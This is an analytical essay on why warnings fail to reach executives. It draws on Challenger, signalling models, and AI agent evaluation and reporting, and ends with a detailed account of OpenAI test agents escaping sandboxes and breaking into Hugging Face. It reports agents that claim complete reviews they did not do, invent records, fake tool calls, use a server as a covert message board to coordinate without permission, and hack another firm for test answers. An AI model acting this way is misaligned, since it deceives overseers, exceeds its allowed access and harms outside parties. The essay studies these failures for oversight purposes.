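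On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Morton Thiokol first recommended against launching. NASA managers found errors in the company's charts and criticized them harshly. The company's staff then left the call to talk among themselves, and its managers reversed the recommendation. People at the other two sites didn't know that the company's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites expected NASA to call off the launch. All but one of the engineers expected more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe said nothing on the call, in keeping with NASA's norms about who could speak.

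Vaughan rejects the story that NASA's managers knowingly gambled, mainly because they had followed the agency's rules, even in the actions that the commission took for violations. The engineers had also recommended launching after each earlier incident, so this was not a case of prudent engineers against reckless managers. Schedule and cost did matter, but Vaughan argues that they did so less visibly, by influencing what everyone regarded as a reasonable standard of proof. On the last evening before the launch, the group demanded rigorous numbers from the people who wanted to stop it, when the judgment of the experts closest to the boosters should have been enough.

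This is persuasive, although documents are better at showing that managers followed rules than at showing what they privately thought, and someone who knowingly takes a gamble may not write it down. Vaughan also acknowledges cases that look more like calculation, such as Ford weighing the cost of redesigning a car against the value of the lives that would be lost with the existing design. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports the structural explanation. Columbia broke apart on re-entry after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, and NASA had come to treat such foam strikes as normal too. Columbia Magazine notes that the official investigation echoed the Challenger findings. However, this isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of the investigation's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

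If Vaughan is right, punishing the managers would have changed little, because their successors would have faced the same reviews and pressures. A chief executive who asks whether anyone is hiding problems with an agent may get an honest "no" from a team that no longer sees them as problems.

### Two estimates of the same risk

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, compares estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. The shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

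The managers' figure may have started at the top as a requirement and never have been an estimate. Feynman cites a study of earlier rockets by the range safety officer, Louis Ullian, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. NASA officials dismissed that record because those rockets had carried no crew. With a crew aboard, they argued, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The Decision Lab suggests that the engineers' estimate likely became rosier at each level of management, but Feynman's account doesn't show that.

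The engineers didn't agree among themselves either. Those at NASA's Marshall center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure for the shuttle's main engines, those at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. A manager who wanted reassurance could have quoted the manufacturer's engineers. But management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was ten times lower than even theirs.

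Feynman also shows how a change of wording can turn a warning into reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong. An executive who heard "safety factor of three" would have concluded from an accurate measurement that the rings were safe.

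### How much can a biased report tell a board?

Bad news can weaken even when nobody is afraid or has grown used to a fault. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The decision-maker can't verify what the adviser says.

Suppose an agent's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the board sets the agent's autonomy on the same scale. The board wants autonomy to equal safety, and its loss is the square of the difference. The product team knows exactly how safe the agent is but wants autonomy to be 0.1 higher than the board does, and its loss is the square of the difference from its own target.

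If the board took precise figures at face value, a team with an agent at 0.5 would report 0.6. The board would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the team would report 0.7, and so on until the figures meant nothing. The board can only believe something vaguer, such as "low" or "high". Let *a* be the level of safety that divides the two. After "low", the board knows only that safety is between 0 and *a*, so it chooses the middle, *a*/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + *a*)/2. The team will report honestly only if it doesn't care which report it gives when safety is exactly *a*. It then wants autonomy of *a* + 0.1, so this must be halfway between the board's two choices:

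*a* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4

The solution is *a* = 0.3, so the board sets autonomy at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At the dividing line the team wants 0.4, which is equally far from both.

Finer reports would need more dividing lines, and the same condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it, where *b* is the extra autonomy the team wants. With *N* possible reports, the ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two reports and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two don't fit and the board learns nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

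In this model, the board hears very bad news but not moderately bad news. An agent at 0.35 gets the same report as one at 0.95 and ends up with autonomy of 0.65, nearly twice what the board would choose if it had accurate information. The colored status lights that many software projects use have the same weakness if the project team chooses the color, because "green" can include a project that is barely on track.

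The team is worse off too. Its average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact figure. It can't, because it would always be tempted to exaggerate once the board believed its reports.

| Extra autonomy the team wants (*b*) | Most reports the board can believe | Board's typical error if it decides after the report | Board's typical error if the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
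| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 (it learns nothing) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the board would do better in every row to let the team decide. This is a good argument for delegating small decisions, as most companies already do. It is less convincing for an agent that could cause a disaster, because a squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1 can't represent a rare but ruinous outcome. The model also assumes that the board knows how much extra autonomy the team wants, and that this amount is the same however unsafe the agent is. A team that has staked its reputation on a launch might want much more than 0.1.

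### What if the team can prove what it found?

Test logs are harder to fake than opinions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who has a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime, which leads a sensible customer to wonder what the other charts look like.

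Suppose the same product team has a reliable log that reveals the agent's exact safety, and can either show it or keep quiet. The board at first grants autonomy of 0.5 to a team that keeps quiet. A team whose agent is above 0.5 will show the log to get more. A team below 0.3 will also show it, because 0.5 is more autonomy than even that team wants. Only teams between 0.3 and 0.5 keep quiet, and their average is 0.4. Once the board realizes this, it grants quiet teams only 0.4, so only teams between 0.2 and 0.4 keep quiet, with an average of 0.3. This continues until the board takes silence to mean the worst possible result and every other team shows its log.

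Silence rarely has that effect in real companies. One reason, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye gave in 1985, is that the audience often can't tell whether the silent person has any evidence. Suppose only half of teams have tested their agents, and the rest can't prove they haven't. The board's best response to silence is then to grant autonomy of 0.48. Teams that tested and found a safety between 0.28 and 0.48 can stay silent and be mistaken for teams that never tested. A team that found 0.30 gets 0.18 more autonomy than the board would have given it had it known the result. If nine in ten teams test, the best response to silence falls to 0.32. A board therefore benefits from knowing that a test took place even before it sees the results. The appliance seller's directors saw a slide without any test results and couldn't tell whether any existed.

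A team can also avoid learning facts it would want to withhold. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) considers an adviser who must spend resources to learn more and can always choose to learn less. The adviser passes on everything they learn, because they have no reason to spend resources on details they would withhold. The board then hears everything the team knows, but the team has deliberately learned little. A fact that would otherwise have been *not escalated* becomes *not observed*, and an auditor who searches the files for suppressed findings won't find any. This applies less to facts that engineers learn anyway while building an agent, such as the missing cap on refunds.

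### Isn't filtering necessary?

A manager might object that hierarchies are meant to pass on less information, and NASA's experience supports this. Vaughan found that reviewers received so much information about the shuttle's 60 million parts that it obscured many problems. Rules that send more reports to more people can leave everyone less informed, because nobody has time to read them.

But a short report can be neutral or biased. Suppose a board has time for only one word about an agent's safety, "low" or "high". A team that wanted the same decision as the board would draw the line at 0.5, and the board's average loss would be 0.021. A team that wants 0.1 more autonomy than the board draws the line at 0.3, so it reports agents between 0.3 and 0.5 as "high" instead of "low", and the loss rises to 0.031. About two thirds of that loss comes from brevity and one third from the team's bias.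 A board that accepts short reports can still ask who decided where to draw the line.

### Do warnings look clear only in hindsight?

It is easier to tell which warnings mattered after an accident. Vaughan stresses that the booster engineers saw mixed, weak or routine signals, because most flights came back without damage and the exceptions seemed random. Hindsight may also have made Feynman's engineers gloomier in their interviews after the explosion than they would have been a year earlier, but it doesn't affect the count of 121 failed rockets.

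Managers also see many warnings that turn out to be false alarms. Suppose engineers examine 1,000 findings a year, of which 10 are serious. They raise the alarm for nine of those 10 and for 10% of the 990 harmless ones. That makes 108 alarms, of which 99 are false. A manager who dismissed them all would be right 92% of the time but would miss nine serious problems. It would be unfair to judge that manager only by the alarm that preceded an accident.

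Still, some of what looks obvious about Challenger in hindsight could have been seen before the launch. The engineers had the data to convince NASA, although they said afterwards that they had lacked it. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, charted temperature against booster damage for all the launches and found a conclusive link between cold and damage. The records they used already existed on the evening of the call, but nobody had thought to make that chart.

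## Why are the abilities of AI agents especially hard to report?

An AI agent can change between a test and the meeting where executives discuss the results, whereas the seals that worried Morton Thiokol's engineers stayed much the same from one flight to the next. The vendor may replace the underlying model, an engineer may connect another tool or rewrite the instructions, and a manager may cut the computing budget. Any of these may alter what the agent can do, so an evaluation describes only the configuration that the testers ran. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test setup unless it includes how the testers ran the model, which most papers leave out.

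### The same model with different scores

The computing budget is the clearest example. Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a language model may read and write on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
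|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

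On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger barely changed scores, so no simple correction can turn a low-budget score into a high-budget one. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. A company that never changes its test settings may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

The right score to report depends on the decision. The high scores are closer to the best a model can do than to what a customer would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. In half the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was correct, which a business usually can't do. A product manager needs the score at the budget the company will pay for. A security head who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model needs the higher score.

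Researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a model can do. A missing tool, a confusing instruction or a small budget can hide an ability, which is then *not observed* unless someone tries a stronger setup. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting study that put Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old Anthropic model, at 33% on a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. An executive who heard only the first figure would have underestimated the model, even though the test result was accurate.

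Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as a "correct" answer that broke the airline's policy. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks on which an agent could be expected to succeed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. These averages imply that agents managed this on only about 1.6% of the flawed tasks, as one would expect if most of those tasks were close to impossible.

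Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal overall scores, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into improper refunds, credits or upgrades about four times as often. An executive at the appliance seller who compared vendors by overall score would have considered the two about equally good.

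### Results age faster than boards meet

METR, a research group that tests AI models, explains a widely used measure of progress in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a secondary summary of METR's data, the time horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

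*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured models' skill at research on eight AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Suppose that testing an agent takes two weeks and the next quarterly board meeting is then, on average, six and a half weeks away. The board hears the result 8.5 weeks after testing began and can't reconsider its decision until it meets again 13 weeks later, 21.5 weeks after testing began. If an ability doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days.

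| Measure of the leading models | Doubling time | Growth by the time the board hears | Growth by the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks (METR) | 129 days | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Efficiency at research (TasteVal) | 3.0 months | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| Final research score (TasteVal) | 14.6 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The last two rows come from the same experiment, so whoever writes the board paper could make progress look dramatic or fairly calm without stating anything false. The three-month estimate is also uncertain. Sherburn's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which would mean growth of 2.0 to 7.5 times by the next meeting.

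These rates describe the best models available. The appliance seller's agent may run on the same model all quarter, and its abilities may then jump when the vendor or the engineer switches to a newer one. The board also can't infer from growth in ability whether the new model will be harder to talk into a refund. It would make more sense to test a single agent after each change of model, tools or permissions than to wait for the next quarterly report.

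Evaluators have trouble keeping up with new AI agents. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. At the time, it had no figures for three recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Even a current figure is easy to misread. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The even odds of success are an average across such tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be much better or worse. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who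 knew which tasks fell into which third could use it safely for some of them, but the time horizon alone doesn't provide that information.

### What vendors tell their customers

A company that buys an AI agent often knows no more about the agent's safety than the vendor publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the most detailed record of what vendors disclose. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each was general-purpose, publicly available, usable without programming skills, and significant because of public interest or the developer's size or standing. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

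Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which made 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. The gaps were largest for enterprise platforms, the type that the appliance seller would probably use, where 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Developers of 23 agents published nothing about testing by outsiders. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tested its Breeze platform by trying to break into it, but gave neither the method nor the results. Anthropic's Claude Code was one exception, with information for all eight items. Developers had published ability scores for nine of the 30 agents, often without any safety results.

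A vendor with an empty entry may still have run tests, and a large customer might get the results under a confidentiality agreement. The Index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and vendors may have published more since then. But a smaller customer has little bargaining power, and its engineer may know only the weaknesses that the sales material mentions. The engineer may not even know which model the agent is using, because some platforms choose it automatically. Even if staff at such a company reported everything they knew, the executives would still lack the vendor's test results.

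### When the agent writes the report

Many agents finish a task by writing a summary of what they did, which an employee can paste into a report to a manager. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how accurate such summaries are. They had 12 models review collections of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and hid a few faults in each collection. They compared each agent's final report with a log of the files it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

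| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Hidden faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs, and 80% of the reports from those runs were misleading. The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most faults, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. A manager who was falsely told that the review was complete would have no reason to order another one.

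In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to hand parts of the review to other agents and combine the findings. More of these reviews covered every file, but the agents did not report gaps more honestly. Of the reviews that still missed files, 83% to 100% did not disclose the gap, depending on the model.

The rates would probably be lower on easier work. The researchers chose large, complicated collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, and they warn against applying their figures to all tasks. Nobody had told the agents to lie or put them under pressure. One possible explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful, whether or not the agent did the work, but the experiment didn't test this.

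*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes more extreme cases. Some agents gave definite answers even though their logs contained messages such as "No results found!" In the worst cases, an agent invented an entire medical record or policy report, saved it under the name of the file it had failed to find, and used it as a source. Outright invention seems to be less common, however. *DecepEval* (2026), which gave agents incentives to deceive, found that they more often left out limitations or overstated how much they had finished.

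Agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Developers objected to something the agent had done in 16,118 episodes, and in 22.6% of these the agent had misreported its own work. That is about one such episode for every six sessions, though some sessions had several. Episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

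Their count includes only misreports that a developer noticed and complained about. Developers can run the code and see that it fails, so they are much more likely to notice a misreport than an executive who reads a forwarded summary. None of these studies tracked agents' summaries up through a company, so the share of false claims that reach executives is unknown.

### Problems that fit no category

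Staff who notice something odd may not know whom to tell. Suppose the appliance seller's agent tells a customer that a supervisor has approved a refund, when it never asked one. The security team handles intrusions, the software team handles program errors, and the customer service manager handles employees' mistakes, but this incident is none of these. Each could reasonably think the matter belongs to another, and the engineer who found it might not report it to anyone.

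A system that records only damage would also miss most such problems. In more than 90% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only time and trust. The researchers couldn't determine the cause from the log in 27% of all episodes and in nearly half of those that involved misreporting, so an incident form that requires a cause would encourage guessing.

Even with good categories, people disagree about where a case belongs. Two of the researchers, who had written the definitions, separately labeled 100 episodes. They agreed on the cause in 65% and on the severity of the damage in 71%. Busy engineers choosing from a drop-down menu are unlikely to agree more often. If the company's rules send only "serious" cases to an executive, whether the executive sees a case will often depend on who filled in the form.

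But this also shows that useful categories are possible. The researchers built theirs from real episodes and revised them over three rounds, after which only 0.3% of episodes fell under "other" for the type of problem. A company could do the same with its own cases, as long as someone is responsible for reading what staff put under "other" while the categories are being revised.

### Could logs make reporting easier?

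In one respect, agents should be easier to report on than people. An agent's log can include each command, each result and often the model's written reasoning, whereas nobody has a recording of every step that Morton Thiokol's engineers took in their analysis. Because the logs listed the files that agents had opened, Smyth and colleagues could show that the agents had skipped some. An employee can also read a log without confronting a colleague, which removes one of the usual reasons for keeping quiet.

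This works only if the company has the logs and can trust them. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit, for 12 of the 30 agents in their Index. Agents can also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A company should therefore have a separate system record what agents do and store that record where the agents can't edit it.

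Someone must then read the logs. At three minutes each, reading the appliance seller's 5,000 monthly conversations would take 250 hours, more than one full-time employee works in a month. Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is uncommon even among professional evaluators because it takes time and money, and because few people hold them accountable for skipping it.

AI models can do most of the reading, but they make mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' study, a model flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second check rejected 46% of them as unsupported. People reviewed a sample of the rest and found that 93% were genuine. An agent that reviews logs is also doing much the same job as the agents that skipped files and claimed to have read them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behavior in a fixed text is much easier than carrying out a long task, which is plausible.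 A company can also check mechanically which logs the reviewing agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

Someone must also decide which findings matter most. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with the purpose of the analysis, because that affects which mistakes are tolerable. A company looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can accept many false alarms, since a person can check each one and a missed case could be ruinous. A company that wants to know how often its agent breaks the refund policy needs to limit both false alarms and missed cases. Automated ranking is weak at judging the severity of damage, which executives care about most. In Tang and colleagues' study, the model's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64% of cases.

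Finally, someone has to explain the findings in terms that non-engineers understand. A product manager reading the logs of the appliance seller's tests might see only two mistakes in 400 conversations, while the engineer would recognize that the refund limit was missing.

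## What did OpenAI staff know before the Hugging Face break-in, and whom did it reach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents get around their restrictions more than six weeks earlier. The public record is unusually detailed because OpenAI published a long technical report on the case on 26 August 2026, along with a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are OpenAI's accounts of its own conduct, but later reporting and a lawsuit have added to them.

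### From the first sighting to the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. Many of these agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. They needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that supplied it. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

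Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was or whom it told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

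Agents had gained administrator powers over the server the day before, and they used it so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the server. Testing resumed on 7 July. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but OpenAI says the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

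By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mainly to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

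Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it compared findings with Hugging Face and realized that those agents were probably the intruder.

| Date | What staff knew | How far it went | Failure |
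|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen the message board in use and forbidden internet access | Apparently not to the leaders responsible for incidents | Not escalated |
| 27 June | Responders had identified the message board and the test behind it | On-call staff, who advised letting the test continue | Not escalated |
| 5–7 July | Responders knew that somebody had taken over the server | Leaders of the response, who didn't know about the message board | Not escalated |
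| 8–18 July | Nobody is known to have noticed that agents were online again | Nobody | Not observed |
| 19–20 July | Responders had found the agents' activity and linked it to Hugging Face | Executives, as OpenAI stopped the tests | None |

The late-May case is the clearest. The June case depends on who could stop a test. If the on-call staff could, the warning had already reached someone with enough authority, but they did not act on it. OpenAI now plans to define who can make such decisions, which suggests this was unclear in June. In July the leaders acted, but on a narrower problem than the one their colleagues had already seen.

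Incident responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know it existed. The responders only needed to tell their own leaders, so an extra reporting line between departments would not obviously have fixed this.

The 27 June alert is also easy to miss in what OpenAI published. It appears in the body of the technical report but not in the report's table of key events, which does list the 5 July response. The post omits the alert, so a director who read only the post would learn of just one of the two times staff noticed the message board before the break-in.

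### Why the June alert may have looked harmless

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, but they may have thought the alert showed the test working as planned. Agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. A responder who traced signs of hacking to a hacking test could easily have relaxed. The message board should have been harder to dismiss, since it had nothing to do with the skill the test was meant to measure.

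Staff may also have been overloaded. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures said the company often ran many evaluations at once. These moved fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The evaluations also ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

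Staff were also familiar with escapes. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". NASA came to accept damaged boosters in a similar way. In early July, OpenAI's responders found a weakness, blocked it and let testing resume, and about a day later the agents were online again through a different one. One employee's remark is weak evidence about a whole culture, but the events of early July fit the pattern.

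OpenAI wrote that behavior like the agents' does not always fit neatly into the category of safety incident or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several kinds of specialist. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will look for the hole and close it. A specialist in alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its developers intend, would be more likely to ask why agents with separate tasks were helping each other. Closing the hole did not remove the agents' tendency to do so. OpenAI later found that during one of the main model's training runs, agents had increasingly shared data with each other without permission.

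### Two employees who did warn executives

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

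This failure differed from those in May and June. The two employees noticed a problem and told people with the authority to fix it, who gave a reason for going ahead, so the warning was *not acted on*. A promise to protect staff who speak up would have made no difference, because these two had already spoken up.

The emails were about missing monitoring, and nothing suggests that the two employees knew about the message board. If "months" means at least two, they sent the emails by about mid-May, before the internal team's sighting. But the executives' answer may help explain why nobody noticed the agents in July, since deciding not to act on a warning about missing monitoring can leave nobody able to give the next warning. OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. These covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of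 its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

The executives' reply, as the Times described it, was about the schedule. A careful decision to accept the risk would also have included an estimate of what unmonitored agents might do and a condition for reconsidering, and there is no public evidence of either. The executives could still argue that they accepted a known risk, as people in charge have to do. Tests like ExploitGym help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs, so delaying them would hurt safety as well as business.

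OpenAI's reply appears in a Chinese summary of the article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster. According to the same summary, the two employees said OpenAI had added no further security procedures after their warning. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved. Their account doesn't establish who answered the emails.

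According to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), other staff had raised security concerns internally since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A recording device that OpenAI had found in an executive conference room prompted the report, so it is better evidence about the company's general attitude to security than about its agents.

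The AI critic Gary Marcus takes the harshest view of the emails. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he calls for the company to replace its management and compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a car for which Ford had weighed the cost of a redesign against lives. The comparison goes further than the evidence. As reported, the emails show that executives put a release date ahead of better monitoring, but not that anyone foresaw an attack on another company and chose to accept it. It seems more likely that the executives underrated the danger, which is still a serious failing because their own staff had just pointed it out.

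### "Could have" or "should have"?

OpenAI judged its handling of the early signals more harshly in its post than in its technical report. In the report it wrote that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", which is compatible with everyone having behaved reasonably on what they knew. In the post it wrote that they "should have", admitting that someone made a mistake. It also wrote there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

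The appeal to hindsight is only partly convincing. In June the staff could not have known how far the agents would go, and nobody had previously seen a group of agents attack another company without instructions. But the responders had identified the message board two weeks before the break-in. The evidence was also less ambiguous than the booster data NASA's engineers had before the Challenger launch.

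Journalists have emphasized different failures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. That account suggests better monitoring as the remedy. Axios stressed the warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, which suggests a need for better escalation.

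OpenAI emphasizes monitoring, and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is probably a little optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring by studying this incident. More importantly, the alert on 27 June gave the company two weeks' notice, and the people who investigated it understood much of what they saw. Another day's notice would have helped only if the people it reached had made a different decision.

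OpenAI also blames an unusual combination of circumstances. The main model was exceptionally persistent, and ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known break-outs were a single cluster in May and June, involving a few models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI has since dropped. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarizes the interview and notes that on the same day OpenAI disclosed another case of agents reaching the internet without permission, the first since it had taken preventive measures.

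Even if Chen is right about the cause, a company has more chances to notice a cluster that lasts for weeks than a single accident. OpenAI was also slow to tell outsiders about it. The Australian government said that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system.

### Would the new rules have stopped it?

In August, OpenAI set out a new procedure for misbehaving models. It has four main parts.

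- Escalation triggers would specify which behaviors staff must report and how severe each one is. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.
- Monitoring systems notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the people who receive such a page can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
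- Decision rights would settle who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The triggers would have helped in late May. By then the internal team had seen agents coordinate without permission and reach the internet. The triggers would have required it to report both behaviors without having to judge whether they mattered.

The presumption of pausing would have made the biggest difference on 27 June. Responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm, and the test would have stopped unless they had rated the alert as minor. The rule also reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced before the Challenger launch, because the people who want to continue have half an hour to show that it is safe.

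Clear decision rights might have helped on 7 July, because someone who must personally approve a restart has a reason to ask whether other teams have seen anything odd. But that person might have approved the restart anyway. The leaders believed they had found and fixed the weakness, and they would not have learned about the message board just by signing off.

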